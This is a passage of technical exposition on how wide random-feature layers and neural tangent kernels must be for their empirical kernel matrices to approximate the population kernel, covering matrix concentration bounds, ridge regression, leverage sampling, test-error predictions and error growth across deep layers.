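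We can also estimate the width each condition actually needs for the ten groups of identical inputs. The errors between the groups are 45 uncorrelated averages, each roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√m.

| Condition, with 99 percent probability | Width guaranteed to suffice | Estimated actual need |
|---|---|---|
| Operator norm of the error at most 10 | 26,000 | 5,000 |
| Frobenius norm at most 10 | 99,000 | 14,000 |
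| Every entry within 0.01 | 368,000 | 136,000 |

The entrywise method is therefore wasteful mainly because its condition is much stricter than necessary. Even a perfect bound on the largest entry would require 136,000 neurons.

Three refinements together reduce the required width from 26,000 to about 17,000. For sign features, ‖z‖² is exactly n, which makes the variance 10 percent smaller than the general bound. The range is half of what we assumed, because neither zzᵀ nor K has negative eigenvalues. A later chapter of the monograph replaces the factor n in front of the exponential with a small multiple of the intrinsic dimension.

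An error of 10 percent of the largest eigenvalue may still be too large. If the kernel matrix's largest eigenvalue is 100, the error could swamp every eigenvalue below 10. Ridge regression can tolerate this error if the ridge parameter is large enough, but theorems about gradient descent often depend on the smallest eigenvalue.

### The neural tangent kernel at initialisation

In a two-layer ReLU network where only the incoming weights are trained, each neuron contributes an n by n matrix H(w) to the NTK matrix for n inputs of unit length. The entry of H(w) for inputs i and k is xᵢ·xₖ if the neuron is active on both, and zero otherwise. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the expected matrix H. If the NTK matrix at initialisation differs from H by at most λ/4 in operator norm, its smallest eigenvalue is at least 3λ/4.

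In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Simon Du and co-workers bounded the kernel matrix's error entry by entry, which requires each entry to be accurate to λ/(4n). One neuron's contribution to an entry lies in an interval of length at most 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient width of 8n² ln(n(n + 1)/δ)/λ². Du and co-workers used only the simplest concentration inequalities and expected more advanced ones to improve their results.

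Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, replaced this step with matrix Bernstein. Let α be the largest possible norm of H(w) − H, and let β be the norm of the expected square of H(w) − H. The width is then of order (β/λ² + α/λ) log(n/δ), or with constants

m ≥ (32β/λ² + 8α/(3λ)) ln(2n/δ).

In the worst case β is of order n², and the matrix bound improves only a constant factor. Whether β is smaller depends on how the inputs are arranged. H(w) is the matrix of inner products between the inputs, with the rows and columns of inactive inputs set to zero. Its norm is therefore at most G, the largest eigenvalue of the full matrix of inner products, so α is at most G and β is at most G‖H‖. The matrix bound helps when the inputs point in many different directions, so that G is far below n.

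Song and Yang's best case is a set of perpendicular inputs, for which α = 1/2, β = 1/4 and λ = 1/2 for every n. They also drew 100 random inputs in 20 dimensions and 1,000 random weight vectors. The norm of H(w) − H never exceeded 6, though it could in principle have reached 100. If 6 is the maximum, β is at most 36, compared with n² = 10,000, and the matrix bound requires roughly a hundred times fewer neurons than the entrywise one.

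Inputs that share a component are less favourable. Suppose every pair of inputs has a cosine of 0.5. A neuron whose weights align with the shared component is active on almost all inputs, while one whose weights point the opposite way is active on almost none. The norm of H(w) therefore ranges from almost zero to about n/2, and β is about 0.035n². Unprocessed images also share a component because their pixel values are never negative.

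If only the smallest eigenvalue matters, the matrix Chernoff inequality requires a much smaller width. It uses the fact that no neuron's contribution has a negative eigenvalue, so no neuron can reduce the smallest eigenvalue of the sum. *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (2026), which studies networks trained to satisfy differential equations, compares the required widths. Up to the same logarithmic factor, the entrywise requirement grows like n²/λ² and the Chernoff requirement grows at most like n/λ. A width of 29.2 G ln(n/δ)/λ is enough for a smallest eigenvalue of at least 3λ/4.

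With 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.01, the two arrangements give the following widths.

| Inputs | λ | Entrywise | Matrix Bernstein | Matrix Chernoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All perpendicular | 1/2 | 589 million | 423 | 673 |
| Cosine 0.5 for every pair | 1/3 | 1.3 billion | 122 million | 505,000 |

In the second row, almost all of the matrix error is in the direction of the common component, where H has its largest eigenvalue. The matrix Bernstein bound must cover that error, while the Chernoff bound need not. The widths of 423 and 673 are below the number of inputs. This would be impossible for the empirical kernel, whose terms each have rank one, but in the NTK a single neuron can contribute a matrix of rank up to d.

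Some proofs, including that of Zhu's own convergence theorem, use the square of the largest possible norm in place of the matrix variance, which can make the resulting width much larger. Zhu compared the two for tanh networks with both layers trained and inputs drawn at random from a sphere. With 32 inputs in 16 dimensions, an error of 0.3 and δ = 0.01, the bound gives a width of 1.7 million with the squared norm and between 14,000 and 18,000 with the matrix variance, estimated by simulation for ten sets of inputs. For 16 inputs in 8 dimensions, using the matrix variance reduces the width by a factor of 36 to 53.

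An error of 0.3 is too large for the theorem, because Zhu estimates λ at only 0.054 to 0.086 for the 32 inputs. Even the better bound requires between 590,000 and 1.9 million neurons to reduce the error to λ/2. These widths apply only to the matrix at initialisation. For a whole training run of a ReLU network, *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* (Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues, 2022) lists proven widths that fell from order n⁶ to n⁴ and then n², each with further factors of 1/λ.

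### When the logarithm is necessary

The root-mean-square norm of the error is at least √v, and matrix Bernstein bounds the average norm by √(2v ln(2n)) plus the range term. Once we have the right variance, we can therefore improve the bound mainly by reducing the logarithm. For 1,000 inputs, 2 ln(2n) is about 15, so when the range term is small, a better inequality could reduce the width the bound requires by at most a factor of about 15.

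Whether fewer neurons would suffice depends on more than K, v and L. For example, two layers on 1,000 inputs can both have the identity as their population kernel matrix. In the first, the inputs are perpendicular and the neurons are sign neurons. In the second, each neuron responds to just one input, chosen at random, with an activation of √1,000. In both layers ‖z‖² is always 1,000, so the variance and the range are the same, and matrix Bernstein requires 2.6 million neurons for a 10 percent error.

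The sign layer actually needs about 430,000 neurons, according to the known behaviour of the extreme eigenvalues of such matrices. The other layer needs about 2 million. Its kernel matrix is diagonal, and each diagonal entry is proportional to the number of neurons that respond to that input. All 1,000 counts must be within 10 percent of their means, and the largest of many nearly independent errors grows with the logarithm of their number.

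Tropp's examples showing that the logarithm is necessary are also diagonal. In one, each diagonal entry is a normalised sum of independent random signs. The entries approach standard Gaussians, so v is 1 and the norm grows like √(2 ln n). For n = 1,000, the average norm is about 3.4, compared with a bound of 3.9. In the other example, each diagonal entry counts rare events, with one expected per entry. The largest count grows like ln n/ln ln n, so the range term must also include a logarithm, though a slightly smaller one than in matrix Bernstein. The NTK matrix for perpendicular inputs is diagonal too, and matrix Bernstein gives 423 neurons for it, close to the roughly 310 needed.

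Free probability, a theory of random variables that do not commute, explains why the sign layer does better. *Random Matrices, Intrinsic Freeness, and Sharp Non-Asymptotic Inequalities* (Bandeira, 2025) surveys the resulting inequalities. The analysis starts with a random matrix with Gaussian entries, written as a sum of fixed matrices with independent Gaussian coefficients. To bound its norm, one computes the expected trace of its 2p-th power, with p about ln n. This expectation is a sum over all ways of pairing the 2p factors.

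If the fixed matrices commute, every pairing contributes equally. There are up to (2p)ᵖ pairings, and taking the 2p-th root leaves a factor of up to √(2p), which produces the logarithm. If the matrices are far from commuting, the pairings with crossings nearly cancel. Fewer than 4ᵖ pairings have no crossings, and taking the same root leaves a factor of less than 2.

A theorem in the survey extends this to sums of independent bounded matrices. With σ = √v and the range L as before, it states that

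E‖Y‖ ≤ 2σ + C[(sσ)^(1/2) (ln n)^(3/4) + L^(1/3) σ^(2/3) (ln n)^(2/3) + L ln n].

Here s² is the largest eigenvalue of the n² by n² covariance matrix of the entries of Y, and C is an unspecified constant. The logarithms become negligible when s and L are both much smaller than σ. In the sign layer, different entries have uncorrelated errors, and s/σ is about √(2/n), or 0.045 for 1,000 inputs. In the layer whose neurons each respond to one input, s and σ are nearly equal, so the theorem offers no improvement.

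At this size the theorem doesn't improve the guarantee for the sign layer either. With 430,000 neurons, the bound would be 4.6σ even if C were 1, while matrix Bernstein gives 4.0σ. The true norm is close to the bound's leading term, 2σ, but the correction terms are larger than the leading term.

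## How accurate the kernel has to be

Matrix Bernstein bounds the error of a kernel matrix at a given width, but how much error is acceptable depends on the method that uses the matrix. A method that inverts the matrix directly needs every eigenvalue to be accurate, which requires many neurons per input even with a perfect bound. Ridge regression can work with far fewer neurons than inputs.

### Limits that no inequality can beat

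The empirical kernel matrix Kₘ of a layer with m neurons has rank at most m. If m is less than the number of inputs n, some unit vector u in the span of the top m + 1 eigenvectors of K therefore satisfies Kₘu = 0. Since uᵀKu is at least the (m + 1)th largest eigenvalue of K, the operator norm of the error Kₘ − K is at least that eigenvalue, and so at least the smallest eigenvalue of K. If K is the identity, the relative error is at least 100 percent until m reaches n.

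Above that width, random matrix theory gives the actual spread of the eigenvalues. Suppose K is the identity and the features on the n inputs are independent standard Gaussians. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the eigenvalues of Kₘ fill the interval from (1 − √(n/m))² to (1 + √(n/m))² as m and n grow in a fixed proportion. Independent sign features have the same limit, and matrix Bernstein applies to them because they are bounded. The table compares this interval with the matrix Bernstein range for 1,000 inputs, using a failure probability of one percent for Bernstein.

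| Width | Marchenko–Pastur range | Range allowed by matrix Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| n | 0 to 4 | 0 to 18.7 |
| 10n | 0.47 to 1.73 | 0 to 3.58 |
| 100n | 0.81 to 1.21 | 0.42 to 1.58 |

Matrix Bernstein cannot rule out a singular matrix until the width reaches about 41n, although the smallest eigenvalue is already near 0.47 at width 10n. A sharper inequality would close this gap, but it could not narrow the ranges in the middle column.

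### The error measure for ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression fits a function to n inputs with responses y₁, …, yₙ. Its prediction at a new input x is Σᵢ αᵢK(xᵢ, x), where α = (K + γI)⁻¹y and γ > 0 is the *ridge*. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue μ, the fitted values keep a fraction μ/(μ + γ) of the response, so the method reproduces components with eigenvalues far above γ and suppresses those far below it.

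The fitted values are K(K + γI)⁻¹y, which equals y − γ(K + γI)⁻¹y. Replacing K with Kₘ therefore changes only the inverse. Write A = K + γI and

E = A^(−1/2) (Kₘ − K) A^(−1/2).

Then Kₘ + γI = A^(1/2)(I + E)A^(1/2), and its inverse is A^(−1/2)(I + E)⁻¹A^(−1/2). If the operator norm of E is at most ε < 1, then (I + E)⁻¹ differs from the identity by at most ε/(1 − ε). Since A⁻¹ has norm at most 1/γ, the fitted values change by at most ε/(1 − ε) times the length of y.

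The norm of E is the *ridge-weighted error*. It divides the error along each eigenvector by μ + γ, where μ is the eigenvalue and γ is the ridge. A large absolute error therefore contributes little where the eigenvalue is also large, and no error contributes more than its size divided by γ. In the identity example at width n, the error has norm 3 and the finite-width kernel's smallest eigenvalue is 0. With a ridge of 10, the weighted error is 3/(1 + 10), or about 0.27.

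Avron, Musco and colleagues (2018), in *Random Fourier Features for Kernel Ridge Regression*, write the same condition as (1 − ε)(K + γI) ≼ Kₘ + γI ≼ (1 + ε)(K + γI). They prefer it to entrywise bounds because it leads directly to a guarantee on the regression. The condition also makes Kₘ + γI useful as a preconditioner, which can speed up solving the exact problem iteratively.

### Effective dimension and leverage

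The *effective dimension* of a kernel matrix at ridge γ is

D = tr(K(K + γI)⁻¹) = Σᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + γ).

An eigenvalue far above γ adds almost 1 to this sum, and one far below γ adds almost nothing. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) describes D as a continuous proxy for the rank, and D equals the rank when γ = 0.

D also measures how much noise the regression fits. Suppose each response is a true value fᵢ plus independent noise of variance σ². Avron and colleagues bound the expected squared error at the training inputs by

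(γ/n) fᵀ(K + γI)⁻¹f + σ²D/n.

The first term accounts for bias and the second for noise. Using an empirical kernel with weighted error ε multiplies the bias term by at most 1/(1 − ε). The noise term does not grow on average, because μ/(μ + γ) is a concave function of μ. We use ε = 1/2 below because it at most doubles the bias term, which is tolerable for many purposes.

To find the width, let z be a neuron's vector of activations on the n inputs. The neuron's *leverage* is ℓ = zᵀ(K + γI)⁻¹z. Leverage is high when the neuron responds strongly in a direction where K has small eigenvalues, so few other neurons respond strongly in that direction. Han, Zandieh and Avron show in *Random Gegenbauer Features for Scalable Kernel Methods* (2022) that the average leverage over random neurons is exactly D.

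After weighting, each neuron contributes the matrix A^(−1/2)zzᵀA^(−1/2), whose operator norm is the neuron's leverage. Let ℓ_max be the largest possible leverage, and assume it is at least 1. The square of the weighted matrix is ℓ times the matrix itself, and the expectation of the matrix is A^(−1/2)KA^(−1/2), which has norm below 1. The matrix variance and the range in Bernstein's inequality are therefore both at most ℓ_max/m, and a sufficient width is

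m ≥ 2ℓ_max(1 + ε/3) ln(2n/δ)/ε².

If we know only that the features are bounded by B, the best general limit is ℓ_max ≤ nB²/γ, because ‖z‖² is at most nB².

### An example on a circle

For 1,000 inputs evenly spaced around a circle and a layer of sign neurons, the population kernel is 1 − 2θ/π, as before. The large eigenvalues of its matrix are about 405/k² for k = 1, 3, 5, …, each occurring twice. Half of the 1,000 eigenvalues are zero because opposite inputs always get opposite signs. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue is 0.004.

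Every neuron outputs +1 on one half of the circle and −1 on the other, so the activation vectors are all rotations of one another. They all have the same leverage, which must then equal D. The next table gives the width that guarantees a weighted error of at most 1/2 with 99 percent probability. The last column gives the width that guarantees this indirectly, by making the operator norm of the error at most γ/2.

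| Ridge γ | Effective dimension D | Width from leverage | Width from operator norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 360 | 4,300 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 1,140 | 399,000 |
| 1 | 31.6 | 3,600 | 39.6 million |

The numbers in the last column would be large even with a tighter inequality. At a ridge of 1, the largest eigenvalue, 405, would have to be accurate to within 0.5, which takes about 3 million neurons. Ridge regression doesn't need that accuracy, because it keeps more than 99 percent of the response along the corresponding eigenvector either way.

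The ridge also lowers the minimum width set by rank. If the weighted error is at most 1/2, the same argument as for the operator norm shows only that the width must be at least the number of eigenvalues above γ, which is 20 at a ridge of 1.

Bach (2015), in *On the Equivalence between Kernel Quadrature Rules and Random Feature Expansions*, proved upper and lower bounds on the number of features that depend only on the kernel's eigenvalues and agree up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound holds for any choice of features, while the upper bound requires drawing them from a special distribution.

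### Sampling neurons by leverage

That distribution draws each neuron with probability proportional to its original probability times its leverage ℓ. We then multiply the neuron's outer product by D/ℓ so that the expectation is still K. Every rescaled neuron has leverage D, so D replaces ℓ_max in the width. This is the smallest possible value, because the largest leverage can't be below the average, which is D.

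Leverage sampling doesn't help the sign neurons on the circle, but it does help a different set of features for the same kernel. The function 1 − 2θ/π is also the expectation of cos(kθ) when k is an odd number drawn with probability proportional to 1/k², so we can use a sine and a cosine for each random frequency. On the 1,000 inputs, the rarest frequency pattern comes up about eight times in a million draws. At a ridge of 1, its leverage is 996, compared with an average of 31.6. Matrix Bernstein requires about 20,300 frequencies with ordinary sampling and 1,800 with leverage sampling. Each frequency supplies two features, so leverage sampling needs 3,600 features, the same number as for sign neurons.

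Exact leverage depends on the full kernel matrix, which random features are meant to avoid computing. *Scalable and Adaptive Distribution Regression via Random Features* estimates the matrix from a pool of candidate features and scores the candidates with that estimate. For the Gaussian kernel, Avron and colleagues constructed a distribution that approximates the leverage and is easy to sample. Their width bound for this distribution grows exponentially with the input dimension, so the distribution helps only with low-dimensional data. They also proved that their bound for ordinary Fourier sampling is tight for the Gaussian kernel, so a better proof could not remove the need for their distribution.

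### When √n log n features are enough

More data reduces the need to suppress noise, so the ridge should shrink relative to the largest eigenvalue, which grows in proportion to n. Rudi and Rosasco set γ = √n in the notation used here. The general limit on leverage, nB²/γ, is then B²√n, and Bernstein's bound gives a width of order √n log n.

Their theorem shows that this width is enough for prediction on new inputs. It concerns the *excess risk*, the expected squared error on a new input minus that of the best function in the kernel's function space. With

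m = c₀√n ln(108B²√n/δ)

random features, the excess risk is at most c₁ ln²(18/δ)/√n with probability at least 1 − δ. Exact kernel ridge regression has the same rate, and no method can improve on it in the worst case. Earlier results had required a number of features proportional to n. The saving in computation is large: the time falls from order n³ to order n², and the memory from n² to n^1.5, up to logarithms.

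The theorem assumes that the features are continuous and bounded, with B at least 1, that the data are independent draws from one distribution, and that the sample exceeds a minimum size. Its simplest form also requires bounded responses. The most restrictive assumption is that a best function exists in the kernel's function space, which contains the functions whose components along the kernel's eigenfunctions shrink fast enough as the eigenvalues shrink. For a million inputs, B = 1 and δ = 0.01, the width is about 16,200 times c₀, so the result's practical value depends on c₀.

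Faster rates need a smaller ridge, and the general limit on leverage then requires more features. In the extreme case where the effective dimension stays bounded, the full kernel can reach an excess risk of order 1/n, but Rudi and Rosasco's theorem for ordinary sampling requires order n features. Leverage sampling needs only a constant number, up to a logarithmic factor. *On the Generalization Properties of Learning the Random Feature Models* (2025) finds a similar difference for features with learnable activation functions. Ordinary sampling requires a number of features proportional to log D divided by the target excess risk, while leverage sampling requires order D log D.

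Rudi and Rosasco did not prove lower bounds on the number of features. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, found the smallest sufficient number under stronger assumptions. Suppose the kernel's eigenvalues fall like 1/k² and the target function is only just smooth enough to belong to the function space. Rudi and Rosasco's theorem then gives a sufficient width of order n^(2/3), while the smallest sufficient width is of order n^(1/3). For a million inputs, these widths are 10,000 and 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

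The two exponents correspond to the two leverage figures above. The best ridge in this case is of order n^(1/3), so the general limit n/γ is of order n^(2/3), and the effective dimension is of order n^(1/3). Defilippis and colleagues assume that quadratic forms in a neuron's eigenfunction values stay close to their means. Leverage is such a form, so the assumption makes neurons with unusually high leverage very rare. The assumption is strong, and they acknowledge that many nonlinear models violate it.

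### Predicting the test error without an accurate kernel

Concentration bounds justify replacing Kₘ with K. A *deterministic equivalent* is a formula for the test error at a given width and number of inputs, and it already includes the effect of an inaccurate kernel. The weights and inputs are random, but the test error is usually close to the formula's value.

The formula is simplest when data are unlimited and only the width limits the fit. Let μₖ now be the eigenvalues of the kernel over the whole input distribution (roughly those of the kernel matrix divided by n), and let βₖ be the target's component along the kth eigenfunction. In Defilippis and colleagues' result, one first solves

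m = Σₖ μₖ/(μₖ + ν)

for ν. The test error is then ν Σₖ βₖ²/(μₖ + ν). A narrow layer thus behaves as if it had an additional ridge ν, at which the effective dimension equals the width. With limited data, a second equation adds the effect of n. Under the paper's assumptions, the relative error of the prediction typically shrinks like 1/√m + 1/√n, up to logarithms. The formula also closely matched simulations on 300 images of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST data set.

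Suppose a layer on the circle has m = 100 sign neurons and the target is a single cosine wave around the circle. The formula gives ν = 0.0001 and a test error of 0.025 percent of the target's variance. This is the right order of magnitude, but only about half the error we get by direct calculation. The neurons can produce any step function that changes value only at their 100 random boundaries and takes opposite values at opposite points. The best fit is the average of the cosine between neighbouring boundaries, and its expected error is about π²/(2(m + 1)(m + 2)), or 0.048 percent.

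The formula has the right dependence on width but underestimates the error by almost half. It assumes that a neuron's eigenfunction values vary nearly independently, which fails here because a single angle determines them all. Both figures are tiny even though Kₘ approximates K poorly. On the 1,000 inputs, Kₘ has rank at most 100, while K has rank 500, and the operator norm of Kₘ − K is typically at least 36, about 9,000 times the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of K.

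In *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, Song Mei, Theodor Misiakiewicz and Andrea Montanari replace concentration of the whole matrix with conditions on the eigenfunctions. The main condition, *hypercontractivity*, requires the higher moments of any combination of the leading eigenfunctions to be at most a constant times the corresponding powers of its mean square. Such a combination cannot be small almost everywhere and very large on a few inputs. The same must hold for the eigenfunctions viewed as functions of the weights. The theorem also needs a gap in the eigenvalues.

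Under these conditions, the smaller of m and n determines the test error. The regression learns the target's components along the leading eigenfunctions and misses the rest. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions, it learns the polynomial part of degree s if the smaller of m and n lies well between dˢ and dˢ⁺¹.

One of the paper's experiments uses d = 50 and a target with 40 percent of its variance in each of degrees one and two, and 10 percent in each of degrees three and four. With 20,000 neurons and a million inputs, at least 980,000 eigenvalues of Kₘ are zero. The limit theorem, applied directly at d = 50, still predicts the test error. The layer should learn degrees one and two and miss 20 percent of the variance, whereas the full kernel would also learn degree three and miss only 10 percent.

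To match the full kernel here, the width must exceed n by a factor of a small power of n. This is consistent with the smaller width of √n log n in Rudi and Rosasco, because the two results use different settings and standards. Rudi and Rosasco consider the worst target in a function space of fixed dimension. They count two methods as equally good if their errors shrink at the same rate, so a layer can meet their standard with twice the full kernel's error. Mei and colleagues consider one target at a time, let the dimension grow with n, and compare the errors themselves.

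### Kernel error as a stand-in for prediction error

A small ridge-weighted error guarantees that the fitted values are close to those of the full kernel. The fitted values can also be close when this error is not small, as the cosine on the circle shows. The ordinary operator norm is an even poorer guide because it can move in the opposite direction from the test error.

This happens near m = n when the ridge is very small. In the identity example, as the width grows from n/2 to n, the operator norm of the kernel error falls from 4.8 to 3, but the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Kₘ also falls, from 0.17 to almost zero. A fit without a ridge divides by that eigenvalue, so it amplifies noise far more at width n, even though the kernel is more accurate there. According to Defilippis and colleagues, the test error at m = n grows like 1/√γ as the ridge γ goes to zero.

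In *Conditioning of Random Feature Matrices*, Chen and Schaeffer (2021) used n = 100 training points in three dimensions and up to 500 features. The test error peaked at 100 features, as did the condition number of the feature matrix, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. They proved for Fourier features that this matrix is well conditioned once the width differs from n by a logarithmic factor in either direction. A layer much narrower than n can therefore predict better than one of width n, despite its larger kernel error.

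Even with a substantial ridge, the test error averaged over random layers differs from the test error of the average kernel, because the predictions depend nonlinearly on Kₘ. In *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models*, Kim (2026) calculated the leading term of this difference, which is proportional to 1/m and depends on the covariances between errors in different kernel values. Kim tested the correction on networks with frozen features, 32 training inputs and widths from 256 to 2,048. At a ridge of 0.1, using the average kernel alone gave a visible error in the predictions. On conservative estimates, adding the covariance term reduced this error by a factor of at least 10.7 in all 126 comparisons, with a median of 72.

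The correction becomes unreliable when kernel errors are large relative to the ridge. Kim measured this with the norm of (K + γI)⁻¹(Kₘ − K), where K is the average kernel at the given width. This norm is never smaller than the ridge-weighted error. Across widths and ridges, it had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the relative error remaining in the test-error prediction. Width alone predicted this error poorly, since a wide layer with a tiny ridge could be less predictable than a narrower one with a larger ridge. The experiments used synthetic targets with one-dimensional inputs, so the exact correlations may not carry over to real data.

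Kim also proved that no statistic of the kernel on the training inputs can determine the correction to the test error in general. Suppose two models have identical features on every training input. At some new input, one model's features are all zero, while the other's are copies of its features on the first training input. The two models have the same training kernel matrix for every draw of the weights, but they make different predictions at the new input. In the experiments, a correction based only on the training kernel moved the predicted test error in the wrong direction for all three test distributions. Predicting the test error also requires knowing the kernel values between training inputs and new inputs, and how their errors vary together with those in the training matrix.

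## Deep networks at initialisation

The bounds so far apply to a layer whose neurons are independent draws. In a deep network at initialisation, this is true only of the first hidden layer. The neurons in the second hidden layer all receive the same random activations from the first, so if the first layer responds too strongly to an input, they all tend to be too active as well. Widening the second layer does not correct this. With 100 ReLU neurons in the first layer, K(x, x) is typically off by 22 percent, and a second layer of a million neurons reproduces that error almost exactly.

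### Independence given the layer below

Let h(x) be the vector of m activations in one layer, and let neuron j in the next layer receive the weighted sum gⱼ(x) = wⱼ·h(x)/√m, where the weights wⱼ are standard Gaussian. If we fix the lower layer, only the wⱼ are random. Each neuron has its own weights, so the neurons of the upper layer are again independent and identically distributed.

For a pair of inputs x and x′, gⱼ(x) and gⱼ(x′) are then jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance h(x)·h(x′)/m, which is the empirical kernel of the lower layer. The expected product of the two activations in the upper layer is therefore a function F of only three numbers, the lower layer's kernel values at (x, x), (x, x′) and (x′, x′).

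If we multiply ReLU by √2, the population value of K(x, x) stays at 1 in every layer for unit-length inputs, so F depends only on k, the kernel value of the pair. F(k), which Daniely and colleagues call the dual activation, is then twice the earlier formula for plain ReLU, with cos θ = k. Applying F repeatedly gives the population kernel of each layer. For the pair from the first section, with cos θ = 0.6, the kernel value is 0.678 after one layer, 0.733 after two and 0.907 after ten.

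### How errors accumulate

Write k_ℓ for the population kernel value in layer ℓ and k̂_ℓ for the empirical one. The error splits into two parts:

k̂_ℓ − k_ℓ = [k̂_ℓ − F(k̂_(ℓ−1))] + [F(k̂_(ℓ−1)) − F(k_(ℓ−1))].

The first bracket is the sampling error of an average over m independent neurons, so the scalar inequalities apply to it. If the activations are bounded by B, Hoeffding's bound t is the same whatever the lower layer looks like, so it also holds without fixing that layer. (For ReLU the tails depend on the size of the activations passed up, and a proof has to control K(x, x) along the way.) The second bracket is the inherited error. Suppose F changes by at most s times the largest change in its three arguments, and let e_ℓ be the largest error among the pair's three kernel values in layer ℓ. Then

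e_ℓ ≤ s·e_(ℓ−1) + t.

The inner products of the inputs are known exactly, so e₀ = 0 and the error after L layers is at most t(1 + s + … + s^(L−1)). The sampling error t is of order 1/√m, and the sensitivity factor s determines how quickly this bound grows with depth.

The table gives the results for ten layers. The last column is the width of each layer that guarantees a total error of at most 0.1 with 99 percent probability. The calculation assumes activations bounded by 1 and uses a union bound over the three kernel values in each layer.

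| Sensitivity s | Worst-case total | Total if errors are uncorrelated | Sufficient width, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.2t | 1.4t | 18,000 |
| 1 | 10t | 3.2t | 174,000 |
| 1.5 | 113t | 52t | 22.3 million |

A single kernel value in a single layer needs only 1,060 neurons for the same error.

For ReLU and inputs of equal length, s is 1 to first order. For sign neurons, s depends strongly on the pair of inputs. A sign layer always has K(x, x) = 1, and F(k) is (2/π) arcsin k, whose slope is 0.64 at k = 0, 4.5 at k = 0.99 and infinite at k = 1. In a layer of 4,096 sign neurons, Bernstein's bound at k = 0.99 was 0.0081. An error of that size can grow to 0.05 in the next layer, before that layer adds its own sampling error. But the population value also drops, to 0.91 in the next layer and 0.73 in the one after. The slope at 0.73 is below 1, so the inherited error shrinks from there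 on.

### Why adding the errors overstates the total

Each layer's sampling error has mean zero conditional on the layers below, so the sampling errors of different layers are uncorrelated and partly cancel. The recursion does not account for this, because it takes every layer's error to be the full t and in the same direction. Adding the variances of the errors instead of their sizes, which is correct to first order, gives the third column of the table. The gain is large at s = 1 but only about a factor of two at s = 1.5, where the errors of the lowest layers dominate the sum and the other errors are too small to cancel much of them.

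For ReLU networks, we can calculate the relative variance of K(x, x) exactly. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for positive c, each layer of width m multiplies K(x, x) by an average of m independent terms with mean 1 and variance 5. These averages are independent across layers, so the relative variance after L layers is (1 + 5/m)^L − 1. At a width of 4,096, the standard deviation is 3.5 percent after one layer and 11 percent after ten. By the normal approximation, the error after ten layers stays below about 29 percent in 99 percent of initialisations. Allowing each layer a failure probability of 0.1 percent and adding the ten errors instead gives a vacuous bound of 115 percent.

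The same formula shows that if depth and width grow in proportion, the relative variance of K(x, x) approaches a positive constant, so K(x, x) remains random in the limit. Boris Hanin and Mihai Nica proved in 2020 that the NTK doesn't become constant in this limit either.

A small error in the cosine between two inputs' ReLU activation vectors is multiplied by 1 − θ/π at the next layer, where θ is the angle between the vectors. This factor is below 1 unless the vectors point the same way. In the example pair it rises from 0.74 in the first hidden layer to 0.85 in the ninth, so 14 percent of an error made in the first layer remains in the tenth. If each of the ten layers introduces an error of the same size, the total error in the tenth is 5.0 times that size in the worst case, and 1.8 times if the errors are uncorrelated.

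Kernel errors also matter much less for the distribution of the network's output over initialisations. With the last hidden layer fixed, the output on a set of inputs is exactly Gaussian, with the empirical kernel matrix as its covariance. Over all initialisations, the output is a mixture of these Gaussians, and the errors in the covariance average out to first order. In the ten-layer ReLU example, K(x, x) is typically off by 11 percent, but the output's kurtosis is 3.04, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

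Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, list theorems for any depth in which the distance between the output distribution and its Gaussian limit falls like 1/m, provided the population kernel matrix is nonsingular. Even then, the kernel of any particular network has an error of order 1/√m.

### What the neural tangent kernel adds

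The NTK needs a second set of averages. Let b_ℓ(x) be the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the weighted sums in layer ℓ, which backpropagation computes from the top layer down. The weights that feed layer ℓ contribute the product

(kernel value of layer ℓ − 1) × (b_ℓ(x)·b_ℓ(x′))

to the NTK, up to scaling, and the NTK is the sum of these products over all layers. In the infinite-width limit, the backward factor is itself a product, with one term for each layer from ℓ upwards. Each term is the expected product of the activation function's slopes at the two inputs.

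For ReLU that expected product is 1 − θ/π. This equals the sensitivity above because the derivative of F is always the expected product of the slopes. In the example pair, with ten hidden layers and an output layer, the eleven contributions range from 0.06 for the weights in the lowest layer to 0.91 for the output weights and add up to 4.36. For an input paired with itself, each contribution is 1 and the NTK is 11.

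The forward argument relied on each layer's weights being independent of everything below. The backward pass has no such independence, because each weight matrix multiplies a vector that depends on it. The vector contains the slopes of the layer above, which are determined by the weighted sums that the same matrix produced in the forward pass. Jacot and colleagues computed the limiting NTK as if the backward pass used an independent copy of the weights, a heuristic known as the gradient independence assumption. Greg Yang justified it in 2020, but only for infinite width.

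Terjék and González-Sánchez (2025), in *MLPs at the EOC*, bounded the error of this assumption at finite width. A neuron's slopes at x and x′ depend on its m incoming weights only through their projections onto h(x) and h(x′). Given these two projections, the weights in the remaining m − 2 directions are still independent Gaussians. Let ρ be the cosine between h(x) and h(x′). For ReLU, the error in the conditional expectation is at most (4/π)√((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)) times the operator norms of two backpropagation matrices, each of order 1/√m up to logarithms. The error vanishes for identical inputs and can become large only for nearly opposite ones.

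The dependence therefore adds an error of order 1/m, which is about 0.0002 at a width of 4,096, whereas 1/√m is about 0.016. Ordinary sampling error is the larger problem for the NTK, because the lowest layer's contribution contains a random factor from every layer above it.

### Widths at the edge of chaos

Gradients shrink exponentially as they pass back through the layers if the initial weights are small, and grow exponentially if the weights are large. A network is at the *edge of chaos* when its weight variance keeps the size of gradients constant on average. Equivalently, the sensitivity factor for two nearly identical inputs is 1. For plain ReLU, the required variance is 2/m, a common default.

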